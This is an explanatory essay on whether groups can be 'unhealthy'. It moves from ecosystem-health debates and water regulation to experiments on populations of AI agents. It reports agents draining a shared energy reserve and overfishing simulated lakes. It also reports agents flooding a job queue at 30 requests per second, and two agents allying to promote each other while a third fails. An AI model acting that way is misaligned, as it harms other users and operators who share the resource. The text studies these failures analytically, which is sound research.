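Glenn Suter, a specialist in ecological risk assessment, criticized the composite indices in 1993. He objected that multiplying carbon per day by a measure of information and a rate of recovery gives a number in meaningless units. He added that nobody can predict the number's value or use it to diagnose a cause, and that a gain in one component can hide a loss in another. The last objection also applies to Karr's index. A stream that scores 3 on all twelve measures gets 36, and so does a stream with six 5s and six 1s, although the second may have lost all its top predators.

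Lackey, then a fisheries scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), objects mainly to how the word "health" is used in politics. Deciding whether to drain a wetland for a cornfield means choosing between things people value. Either the wetland or the cornfield could count as healthy, depending on what people want from the land. A scientist who calls the wetland healthy has made that choice for them and presented it as a finding. Lackey would rather people drop the word and state their objective plainly.

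In *Ecosystem Health*, published in the same journal issue as Rapport's paper, Jamieson (1995) asks whose preferences are at stake. A friend's illness matters partly because the friend dislikes being ill, whether or not anyone else dislikes it. An ecosystem has no likes or dislikes, so the only preferences involved are those of the people discussing it. Jamieson doubts that saying "this clear-cut forest is unhealthy" adds much to their reasons for disliking clear-cuts.

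### How defenders reply

Rapport argues that ecosystem health doesn't require an ecosystem to be an organism, only to be integrated enough internally for stress to break something down. He answers the complaint that ecosystems have no norms by arguing that doctors lack firm norms too, since heart rate, blood pressure and metabolism vary widely between healthy people and in the same person over time. Some regions also have enough lakes for ecologists to work out the normal range. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands exact norms, but data on more lakes would not answer Calow's objection that a lake has nothing to defend.

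Rapport concedes a good deal about the role of values, and had already granted in *Evaluating ecosystem health* that there are no strictly objective criteria for judging health. But he denies that society's approval is enough to make a state healthy, because a healthy system must also be able to maintain itself. However, bad states can also maintain themselves. Rapport mentions the Great Lakes, where a fish community of introduced salmon, alewife and smelt appears to be self-perpetuating. He asks whether anyone would call that community healthy, a question that self-maintenance alone can't settle.

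In *Ecosystem Health*, the philosopher Katie McShane (2004) argues that ecosystems can be literally healthy. She takes health to be a kind of well-being and considers a thing healthy if it retains the structures and functions that are good for it. Critics reply that people draw an ecosystem's boundaries to suit their own interests. She accepts this but points out that people also decide on the categories they use for persons, and nobody concludes from this that persons have no good of their own.

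McShane suggests working out what is good for an ecosystem by asking what someone who cared about it would want for its own sake. In a passage that Gillette and colleagues quote, she recognises that the answer depends on how the ecosystem is defined. If certain species define it, losing one of them threatens its existence, but if energy flow defines it, another species can take over the role without harm to the ecosystem. So even if McShane is right that a lake can literally be healthy, two people who define the lake differently may disagree about whether it is.

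Other defenders think a lake doesn't need a good of its own. Norton (1995), in *Objectivity, Intrinsicality, and Sustainability*, agrees with the philosopher James Nelson that health is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Nelson also held that an ecosystem's illness creates a duty to protect it only if the ecosystem has a good of its own. Norton rejects this as contrary to ecological science.

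A thick concept can still be measurable. Gillette and colleagues use the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's term "mixed claim" for statements that are partly empirical and partly about values, such as "microplastics threaten ecosystem health." Once somebody has specified what counts as health, researchers can test this claim like any other claim about cause and effect.

Somebody could define health in whatever way supports the conclusion they want. When Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar oil platform in the 1990s, two scientists suggested in *Nature* that its metals would resemble the output of hydrothermal vents and might nourish the local ecosystem. If health means nutrient cycling, dumping the platform could have counted as an improvement. Gillette and colleagues conclude that scientists should keep the concept and be open about the values in it. Lackey similarly says that anyone who insists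 on using the term should at least define it clearly and quantifiably.

### What doctors mean by pathology

Philosophers of medicine have a similar debate about human disease. Since the 1970s, Christopher Boorse has defended a statistical account, on which a person has a disease if some part of their body performs its function less efficiently than is typical for their age and sex. A part's function is its contribution to survival or reproduction. On this account, a pathologist can identify disease without asking whether it is bad.

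Wakefield (2014) defends a rival account that defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. An internal mechanism must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of their society. Difficulty learning to read could be a disorder today but not in a society without writing, even if the same mechanism had failed in both.

Boorse (2024) replies that medicine recognises many harmless pathologies. Many chronic diseases cause no symptoms for most of their course, and doctors classify latent tuberculosis as a disorder before the patient notices anything. They also classify as a disorder the infection of Typhoid Mary, a cook who spread typhoid without falling ill. This seems a strong point about how doctors use the word "pathology", although it doesn't show that a harmless abnormality needs treatment.

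The two accounts disagree about harm, but both require something to fall short of its function. This is a problem for the idea of collective-level pathology, in which every agent by definition meets its standard. If no part has failed, a claim of pathology requires the whole to have a function, and Calow argued that ecosystems have no such function.

### How regulators manage without an answer

American water law bases its standards on what people want to do with the water, so regulators don't have to decide whether a lake is ill. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, each state designates uses for its waters, such as drinking supply, swimming or supporting fish, and sets criteria that protect each use. For swimming, the EPA recommends an average of no more than 126 *E. coli* colonies per 100 millilitres. A lake with an average of 200 fails the swimming criterion but may still be fine for irrigation.

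The designated use is openly a value choice, which answers Lackey's complaint, and the law limits that choice. A state that wants to drop fishing or swimming as a goal generally has to show that the water can't attain it. Federal rules also forbid states to designate a river for carrying or absorbing waste, so a polluter can't get a dirty river accepted that way.

The EPA still uses the phrase "ecosystem health". Its page *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Health*, last updated in July 2025, describes it as "a dynamic characteristic rather than a fixed state". The agency tracks it with seven separate indicators, including bird populations and cyanobacteria in lakes, and warns that short records make it hard to tell a normal fluctuation from a trend.

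The European Union's Water Framework Directive of 2000 takes an approach closer to Karr's. For each type of lake or river, a member state describes the reference condition, which is what the water would be like with almost no human alteration. The evidence can come from surviving undisturbed sites, models, historical data or, failing those, expert judgment. The state then calculates an ecological quality ratio between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the water matches the reference. If 20 species of some group should be present and surveyors find 12, a simple ratio is 0.6. For chlorophyll, where more is worse, the fraction is inverted, so a lake with 10 micrograms per litre against a reference of 4 gets 0.4. Countries compare their methods so that a rating of "good" means roughly the same everywhere.

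The directive gives a water body the status of its worst biological element so that a good result cannot hide a bad one. This addresses Suter's objection about hidden losses but produces more false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a lake in good condition, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent.

Canals and reservoirs get a different standard because they have no natural state to return to. Their benchmark is the best ecological condition they could reach given their physical form and use, and regulators base it on the most similar natural water body.

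### Which objections apply to AI agents

Calow's objection is much weaker for a population that somebody designed for a purpose. If a company runs fifty agents to answer customers within a minute, the population has a function, which comes from engineers rather than natural selection. If the agents answer no one, that is a dysfunction in the same sense as a car's failure to brake. But the thousand agents in the request example may belong to hundreds of companies. Each agent and the service would still have a purpose, but the population might not. In that case, an investigator should locate the failure in the service, which exists to answer requests and has stopped doing so.

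Like Wakefield's, the working definition requires harm, so it excludes a service that still answers every request but would collapse under a small surge in requests. An operator has as much reason to look for that condition as a doctor has to look for latent tuberculosis. Measuring resilience is therefore useful even where the word "pathology" doesn't yet apply.

Suter's criticism of composite indices applies fully to agent populations. In the larger of the two surges, traffic nearly doubled while the number of answers fell to zero. Vigour measured by traffic would have peaked when the population was producing no answers, much as a lake full of algae is highly productive.

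Agents have no undisturbed past to serve as a reference condition. De Marzo and colleagues used the default opinion instead, but a default isn't automatically good, just as a pristine forest isn't. Operators can also run copies of a population under light load to learn its normal range, which ecologists can rarely do with a lake. That would show what the agents typically do, but Lackey would still ask why the typical state should be the goal, and the answer may no longer hold when the operator installs a new model.

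The rule for canals is a better precedent. Applied to agents, it would mean comparing a population with the best condition that population could reach, given its design and use. The single planner in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy experiment is a benchmark of this kind. For most populations, a stated purpose, like a designated use, will be easier to apply but also easier to abuse, because an operator who writes the purpose can set it so low that nothing counts as failure. Someone other than the operator would have to set a minimum, as the federal government does when it forbids states to designate waste disposal as a river's use.

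## Exhaustion of shared resources by agents that each follow the rules

A reference condition is easiest to find for a resource that renews itself, such as a fish stock, because the rule for its renewal also determines how much its users can take indefinitely. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their simulated energy reserve on a rule that the biologist Milner Schaefer applied to fisheries in 1954. Anyone can use this rule to calculate in advance when a group will exhaust its supply.

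### How much a reserve can give

Let *S* be the amount in the reserve, *K* its capacity and *r* its growth rate. Under logistic renewal, the reserve gains *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) each round. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty, because there is nothing to grow from, and when it is full, because there is no room. The gain also equals *rK*/4 − (*r*/*K*)(*S* − *K*/2)². The subtracted term is zero when *S* is half of *K* and positive otherwise, so renewal peaks at *rK*/4 when the reserve is half full.

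In the scarcest version of the energy experiment, *K* is 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and *r* is 0.611. Peak renewal is then 9.17 kWh a round, but the four agents' combined demand is 11.0. If they take all 11.0 every round, starting from a reserve of 30, the reserve falls by 1.8 kWh in the first round. Below half capacity, a smaller reserve renews more slowly, so a reinforcing feedback makes the losses grow even though the agents take the same amount each round. The reserve falls by 6.6 kWh in the ninth round and runs out in the tenth.

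The reserve can also run out when the agents take less than peak renewal. If they take a steady 8 kWh, renewal matches it at two levels, 19.3 and 40.7. From anywhere above 19.3 the reserve settles at 40.7, and from anywhere below it drains away, so 40.7 and empty are alternative stable states. As the agents take more, the two levels move toward each other until they meet at 30, when the draw reaches the tipping point of 9.17. The reserve also shows hysteresis. Once it has fallen to 15, it grows again only if the agents take less than 6.9, although taking 8 would have done no harm at 30.

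### The energy-reserve experiment

Each of the four agents manages a "prosumer", someone who both produces and uses electricity. By day the prosumer has 7.25 kWh to spare, which can be stored in its own battery or added to the shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, but can switch off up to 3 kWh of that use. Before any cuts, this leaves a steady shortfall of 2.75 kWh per agent, or 11.0 kWh for the group, which the agents can request from the reserve. If their requests exceed what the reserve holds, each agent gets the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid power covers the rest. Heavy use and deep discharge also wear down the reserve's capacity.

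Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included the warning about future capacity but no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate and had no record of what anyone had drawn in earlier rounds. They saw the current reserve, its capacity and the expected inflow, but not the reserve level at which renewal peaks or the number of rounds (24). A careful agent could still have suspected trouble, because it knew that four prosumers had the same role, and four times its own shortfall was more than the 9.17 kWh of inflow shown on its meter.

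Every run used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. In the four main conditions the researchers changed only the growth rate, so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak renewal. Two further conditions kept the ratio at 1.2. One combined faster renewal with higher demand, and the other let the models reason for longer. Each model had ten runs in each condition, for a total of 180.

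The main measure was the reserve gap introduced earlier, which has this formula:

gap = (1/*T*) Σ max(0, *K*(*t*)/2 − *S*(*t*)) / (*K*(*t*)/2).

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *S*(*t*) the reserve at the end of round *t*, and *K*(*t*) the capacity after wear. These are the mean gaps:

| Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
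| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| 1.2, more reasoning | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |
| 1.2, faster renewal | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

The threshold shows clearly in each model's results, where every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at 1.0. The prompt, demand and starting reserve were the same at both ratios, so a habit of draining whatever the agents shared does not by itself explain the difference.

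At a ratio of 1.2 with ordinary reasoning, the agents left the reserve practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs, on average between the 14th and the 20th round depending on the model. This hurt the agents themselves, who needed more than 93 per cent of their expensive grid power in the second half of the run. The reserve also lost between 5 and 7 kWh of its 60 kWh capacity.

The agents could have saved the reserve with small cuts in demand. If each agent had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour of its 3 kWh of flexible demand every night, the group would have stayed within peak renewal. One agent could have done it alone by switching off roughly 2 kWh. The single planner described earlier kept the gap at zero in all four main conditions, so the depletion was avoidable.

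It is less certain that every agent met its individual standard. Each one submitted permitted actions and protected its supply that night. But its instructions also included thinking about later rounds, and an agent that helps drain its own future supply hasn't done that very well.

### Short-sighted agents or separate interests?

If the agents merely failed to look ahead, the fault might lie in each agent and have little to do with the group. To examine this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how purely selfish players with different discount factors would use the same reserve. A discount factor of 0.95 means that each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, so electricity 13 or 14 rounds away counts for about half as much as electricity now. At 0.90, electricity six or seven rounds away counts for about half as much.

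Selfish players with a discount factor of 0.95 sustained the reserve at every ratio. Those with a discount factor of 0.90 drained it under scarcity. Their gap of 0.582 at a ratio of 1.2 is close to Grok's 0.576. The paper concludes that the model populations behave like impatient optimisers and that self-interest alone did not cause the tragedy.

This corrects the usual account of the commons, in which selfishness is enough to exhaust a shared resource. Impatience alone isn't enough either, since the planner sustained the reserve in all the main conditions even with a discount factor of 0.90. An impatient owner of the whole reserve would therefore have sustained it, but four users with the same preferences ruined it because an agent that leaves a kilowatt-hour in the reserve shares the benefit with three others.

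The fast-renewal results also weaken the match with 0.90. In that condition, selfish players with that discount factor had a gap of only 0.193, while the models had gaps of 0.630 or more. If Grok's agents had weighed the future at 0.90, they should have done far better. Longer reasoning helped Gemini a great deal and the other two models not at all, so it doesn't settle the cause. The researchers say that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal and a failure to coordinate could each have produced these results.

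Like the planner, the selfish players could choose only among simple fixed policies, and the search for an equilibrium ignored any gain of less than about 5 per cent from changing policy. The players may therefore still have had some incentive to draw more, even at 0.95.

A simple control would be to give one agent a private reserve a quarter of the size, with the same growth rate. If the agent drained that too, short-sightedness would explain most of the result, and testing a single agent would have caught the problem. If it preserved its own reserve but drained the shared one, sharing would be the cause.

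### Fishing games since 2024

Experiments of this kind became popular with GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and they may talk between catches. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, and the group can't repeat its 75-tonne catch.

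In the 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues, most groups of agents depleted the lake, and even the best model sustained its resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to agents' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models survived more often. Piatti and colleagues found that agents did better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, which fits the idea that they had not worked out those consequences for themselves.

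Such models are now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the game is still in use. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same five measures as the original: survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. Over-usage counts catches above a sustainable share, so it is in effect a standard for individual agents derived from the limit on the total catch. It works because the experimenters know how fast the fish stock grows and how many agents are fishing.

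Later versions show that a group's result depends heavily on how the agents reason about each other. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting the same models. In GovSim, agents that tried to predict what the others would do achieved a total gain of 207, while agents that worked out a division of labour from the situation achieved 400 without additional training.

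In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the five agents can write their own fishing laws as short computer programs and vote on them. They readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by expelling members, but almost never passed them. In the hardest setting, the lake cannot feed all five through fishing alone, so some harm to the group is unavoidable and a collapse is a poor example of collective-level pathology.

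Better reasoning probably prevents some of these failures but may not prevent all of them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation and capable models failed to cooperate even when they had nothing to lose by cooperating.

### When asking for more is always better

Agents can overuse a resource even if it doesn't renew itself. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power (20 trillion calculations per second). The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and more computing power improved their work. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total requested, *X*, exceeded 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/*X*)².

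Under this rule, excessive requests sharply reduce what everyone gets. Five requests for 4 give each agent 4, while five requests for 8 give each agent 2 and waste half the server's power. Yet each agent still gets the most power by asking for 8, so the five agents face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other four ask for 4 each, the fifth gets 4 by asking for 4 and 5.6 by asking for 8, which reduces the others to 2.8 each. Asking for 8 remains the best choice for an agent whatever the others request.

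The researchers told the agents to do good work and avoid throttling, and varied only the priority between them. Throttling occurred under all three versions of the prompt. It was milder when avoiding it came first or when the prompt set no priority, but some agents kept their requests high and left others to cut back. The researchers ran each version only three times, so the exact sizes of the differences don't mean much.

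Keeping the total within 20 is a goal, like "don't overload the service", that nobody can check from one agent's record. If each agent had a limit of 4, the same overload would clearly involve broken rules.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why it matters to check whether anyone could have avoided the harm. Three agents, A, B and C, share one processor, and each needs it for a 6-hour job and then a 4-hour job. After 20 hours, the price rises beyond what they can afford. An agent that finishes a job may move another agent to the front of the queue. When promoting another agent was free, A and C tended to promote each other and complete all their work, while B failed. The paper classifies this as a monopolisation failure.

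But the three agents need 30 hours, so at least one has to miss out. Under the ordinary queue, their first jobs would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours. No agent's second job would have fitted into the remaining two, and none could have paid the $600 it costs at the higher price, because each would have had $500. The alliance hurt B, but it let two agents finish their work instead of none, which is an improvement if the group is judged by completed work.

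### When agents make the same choice at once

Copies of one model may all rush for a shared resource at the same moment, which competing people rarely do because they tend to differ in how greedy, patient or well informed they are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of agents making the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a computer game together, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents free to write any story repeatedly came up with the same title. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents all settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

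In one example, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to coordinate except a queue. The agents soon set up background programs that asked for a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of jobs the system could have accepted, so 117 may have been close to the maximum, in which case the flood merely wasted effort. It is also debatable whether the agents behaved acceptably. Checking a queue is fine, but many engineers would object to a program that does it 30 times a second, even if it were the only one. The example is therefore convincing evidence of how fast similar agents can escalate, but weaker evidence that harmless behaviour added up to harm.

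Yuan and colleagues explain part of the problem mathematically. Suppose *N* agents each pick one of *K* targets independently, and because they are copies, they all have the same probabilities of picking each target. The chance that they pick *N* different targets is then at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

With eight targets, the limit on the chance that all agents pick different targets is 7/8 for two agents and about 0.21 for five. Agents reach this limit by choosing each target with equal probability, and any shared preference for a particular target makes collisions more likely. However, the chance that they all pick the same target can be as high as 1.

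In one test, two agents had to collect eight balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With randomness switched off, the agents never finished. They chose the same ball, noticed the collision, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference by itself. The agents did somewhat better when they tried to predict each other's choices, although the predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time when the agents needed to choose different balls.

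The successful method had each agent derive a plan for both of them and take the part that matched its label. This raised the success rate from 71.1 to 99.6 per cent across the whole benchmark, which also includes targets that agents must take together. The agents' similar reasoning, which is harmful in another arrangement, is useful here because it leads them to the same plan, and their labels determine who does what.

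The energy reserve falls somewhere in between. Its agents didn't have to choose different actions, and four copies that all held back would have done well. But similar agents make any mistake consistently. Grok's ten runs at a ratio of 1.1 had a mean gap of 0.355 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so no run went better because an agent happened to be more careful.

Crowding can also ease with newer models. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together for 12 hours and measured the fraction of their proposed changes that were merged into the shared code. For the older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this fraction fell steeply as the groups grew. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but many conflicted and few were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet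 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to differ more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and makers, but it still expects them to be much more alike than people in the same situation.

### Systems built for human effort

Outside the laboratory, the shared resource that runs out is often people's time. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument using the example of a government agency that must consider public comments. Comments used to take effort to write, which kept their number low enough for staff to read them. AI removes most of that effort, but staff must still read the comments. Each sender gains by submitting more, which slows the comment process for everyone.

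The argument explicitly assumes that the AI systems do what their users intend. If the comments are polite and relevant, a safety test of the model would not flag any of them, however many there are. The problem can also arise without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections.

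Agencies could use AI to sort the comments, but then some people could go unheard because of the program's errors. Fees and complicated forms would reduce the number of comments, but they would burden people with little money or time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also consider the objection that institutions will adapt, as they did to the printing press. They answer that AI leaves institutions years to adapt instead of decades, but this forecast may be wrong.

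Their example of one citizen generating thousands of comments doesn't quite fit the idea of a harm without a culprit, because a limit of one comment per person would make that citizen a rule-breaker. The harder case is a hundred thousand citizens who each ask an assistant to send one comment.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar problem in which competing booking agents reserve restaurant tables they may not need, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go hungry outside half-empty dining rooms. They stress that each system performs flawlessly against its objective. But the objective is weak, because it allows fake bookings, which most people would consider unacceptable whatever the other agents did.

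Events so far have been more mixed than either scenario. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that downloads of its images and videos were using 50 per cent more bandwidth than in January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, and the foundation keeps copies of those close to its readers. Crawlers, the programs that copy websites in bulk, also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the central servers.

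A crawler that copies freely licensed pages at a reasonable speed does nothing wrong, so part of this load may well come from acceptable behaviour. Other crawlers ignore a site's stated limits or disguise themselves as ordinary visitors. The foundation measured the share of bots, but it inferred, plausibly, that demand for AI training data was behind the growth. Even if that is right, this isn't a case of AI agents, because most crawlers are ordinary programs that collect text and images for AI developers and decide very little themselves.

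Curl, a free program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5 per cent of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team, sometimes for hours. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying rewards for reports.

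The senders were mostly at fault here. Anyone can fault a report of a nonexistent bug without looking at the other reports, so the overload was the sum of many individual failures. Stenberg estimated AI's share of the reports by reading them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably separate human from AI-written text on a large scale, so the share would be hard to measure firmly.

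Accurate reports could also overload maintainers, and that overload would be harder to blame on anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects and found 266 vulnerabilities, about 18 per project, that a separate agent judged to be new and valid. A maintainer who received that many reports at once would have weeks of work without being able to fault any of them, and several companies could be running such searches at the same time.

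Conference reviewers may be closest to this situation. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, showed 1,665 submissions. The two previous editions drew about 800. If that figure applies to each of them, submissions have roughly doubled. At three reviews per paper, the conference would need about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The organisers had already limited each author to five papers and required a video in which an author explains the work. They said AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

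An author who submits a correct paper, explains it on video and stays within the limit has followed the rules, which allow the use of AI. The timing and the organisers' experience suggest that AI contributed to the increase, but a count of submissions doesn't show who or what wrote them. More submissions also mean more work for reviewers, but calling this a collective-level pathology would require evidence that reviewing had suffered, for instance that reviewers missed more errors than before or that good papers waited longer for a decision.

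## Feedback that runs away in populations of agents

A runaway needs a feedback loop, whereas a shared reserve can run out simply because too many agents draw on it. Whether a loop runs away depends on its gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a deviation. At a gain of 1.5, a deviation of 100 grows to 150, then 225, then about 338, while at a gain of 0.5 it shrinks to 50, then 25, and soon becomes negligible.

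In the request example, the gain was 2 when refusals used capacity, because any gap between the number of arrivals and 7,000 doubled every minute. When refusals used no capacity, the gain was exactly 1.

A loop with a gain below 1 can still do damage if something keeps pushing it. If *g* is the gain, a push of 100 in every round eventually adds up to 100/(1 − *g*), which is 200 at a gain of 0.5, 1,000 at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. Balancing loops have a negative gain, and they can also run away if it is below −1. For example, if all agents back off after a busy minute and return after a quiet one, each swing may be larger than the last.

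When two programs react to each other, the gain of the feedback loop is the strength of one program's reaction multiplied by the strength of the other's, so nobody can calculate it from one program's settings alone.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a biologist in Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes the pattern Eisen found by tracking the prices of the two new copies. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

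The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. In ten rounds, bordeebook's price rose from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Left alone, the same two rules would have brought bordeebook's price back to its peak in about 51 days.

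Each pricing rule makes sense on its own. Eisen assumes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings. To fill an order, it would have had to buy the book from profnath, so it needed a higher price. If its rival's price had been fixed, either program would have changed its own price once and stopped. Because each program responded to the other, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17 per cent was enough to keep both prices rising.

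The case is a rather weak example of collective-level pathology. The harm was negligible, since anyone could still buy a used copy for $35.54, and the sellers used fixed formulas rather than AI agents. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A reviewer looking at just one program could have demanded a price ceiling, so the standard for individual programs was arguably too weak. But a ceiling would only have limited the damage. The gain would still have been above 1 at every price below the ceiling, so the price would have climbed to it and stayed there.

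### Following the majority

Opinions can also run away, but only as far as unanimity. De Marzo and colleagues studied this with groups of 50 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw which opinion each of the other 49 supported and had to state its own. The prompt didn't tell it to agree with anyone or reward it for agreeing. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, including its own last answer.

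The group's state is *m*, the share that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B, so it ranges from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). In one test, A was "gender self-identification" and B was "biological sex classification". Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B always settled on A when they started evenly split, and nearly always settled on B when 90 per cent of the agents started with B. From some starting points in between, some groups settled on A and others on B. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting split.

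De Marzo and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In almost all cases, one formula fitted the probability that an agent picks A:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and conformity, *β*, determines how steep it is. At *β* = 0 the agent ignores the others and picks at random, while at a high *β* even a small majority nearly decides its answer. The bias, *h*, acts like an extra majority that is always present. An agent with *h* = 0.1 is as likely to pick A as B when 55 per cent of the others support B, which is a visible majority of 0.1 for B.

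Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. At an even split the agent picks A 60 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the others support B, it picks A only 12 per cent of the time. The table follows large groups of such agents for several values of *h*, with *β* always at 2:

| Bias *h* towards A | Chance of picking A at an even split | Starting support for B above which B wins | Support for B once it has won |
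| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 71% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 77% | B never wins | – |

Somewhere between a bias of 0.2 and 0.3, the state in which B wins disappears. Loop gain explains where.

Imagine asking all the agents at the same moment. (The experiment asked them one at a time, which changes the speed but not where the group can settle.) A share *P*(*m*) of them picks A, so the new majority is 2*P*(*m*) − 1, or tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. The group therefore rests wherever

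*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)].

If *m* moves slightly away from a resting point, the right-hand side moves by *β*(1 − *m*²) times as much, a factor called the loop gain. Small deviations die out if the gain at that point is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow and the group leaves. The gain cannot exceed *β*, so a group with *β* below 1 has only one resting point and cannot lock.

As the bias towards A increases, the resting point at which B wins moves closer to an even split, and its gain rises. It vanishes when the gain reaches 1, which happens at *m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*). Putting that value into the equation for resting points and solving for *h* gives the largest bias against which a group can stay locked:

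*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At *β* = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. At *β* = 3 it is about 0.43, so more conformist agents can stay locked against a stronger bias.

To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 pairs at random for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95 per cent of the agents against the model's bias. As the formula predicts, groups tended to stay against the bias for pairs below the boundary and returned to it for pairs above. More than 60 per cent of all pairs lay below the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less and had fewer pairs below the boundary.

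### Tipping a group and tipping it back

A group that can lock also shows hysteresis, as some lakes do. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents that always supported B to a group of 50 ordinary ones, and later removed them. On the gender question, the ordinary agents switched to B and stayed there after the removal. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

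The theory also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group. With *z* stubborn supporters of B for each ordinary agent, the majority that an ordinary agent sees changes from *m* to (*m* − *z*)/(1 + *z*). Substituting this into the equation for resting points gives the *z* at which the state where A wins disappears. For the invented agents with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, about 15 stubborn agents tip a group of 50 from A to B. The group then stays with B even if all 15 are removed. Bringing it back takes about six agents that always support A, even though every ordinary agent leans towards A to begin with.

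De Marzo and colleagues checked such predictions by slowly adding stubborn agents on one side, removing them, adding them on the other side and then reversing the process. The measured tipping points agreed well with the theory across models. For some pairs, a population tipped when fewer than 10 per cent of its agents were stubborn. The agents respond to the list they see, so a minority that posts more than its share, or someone who makes up the list, could have the same effect.

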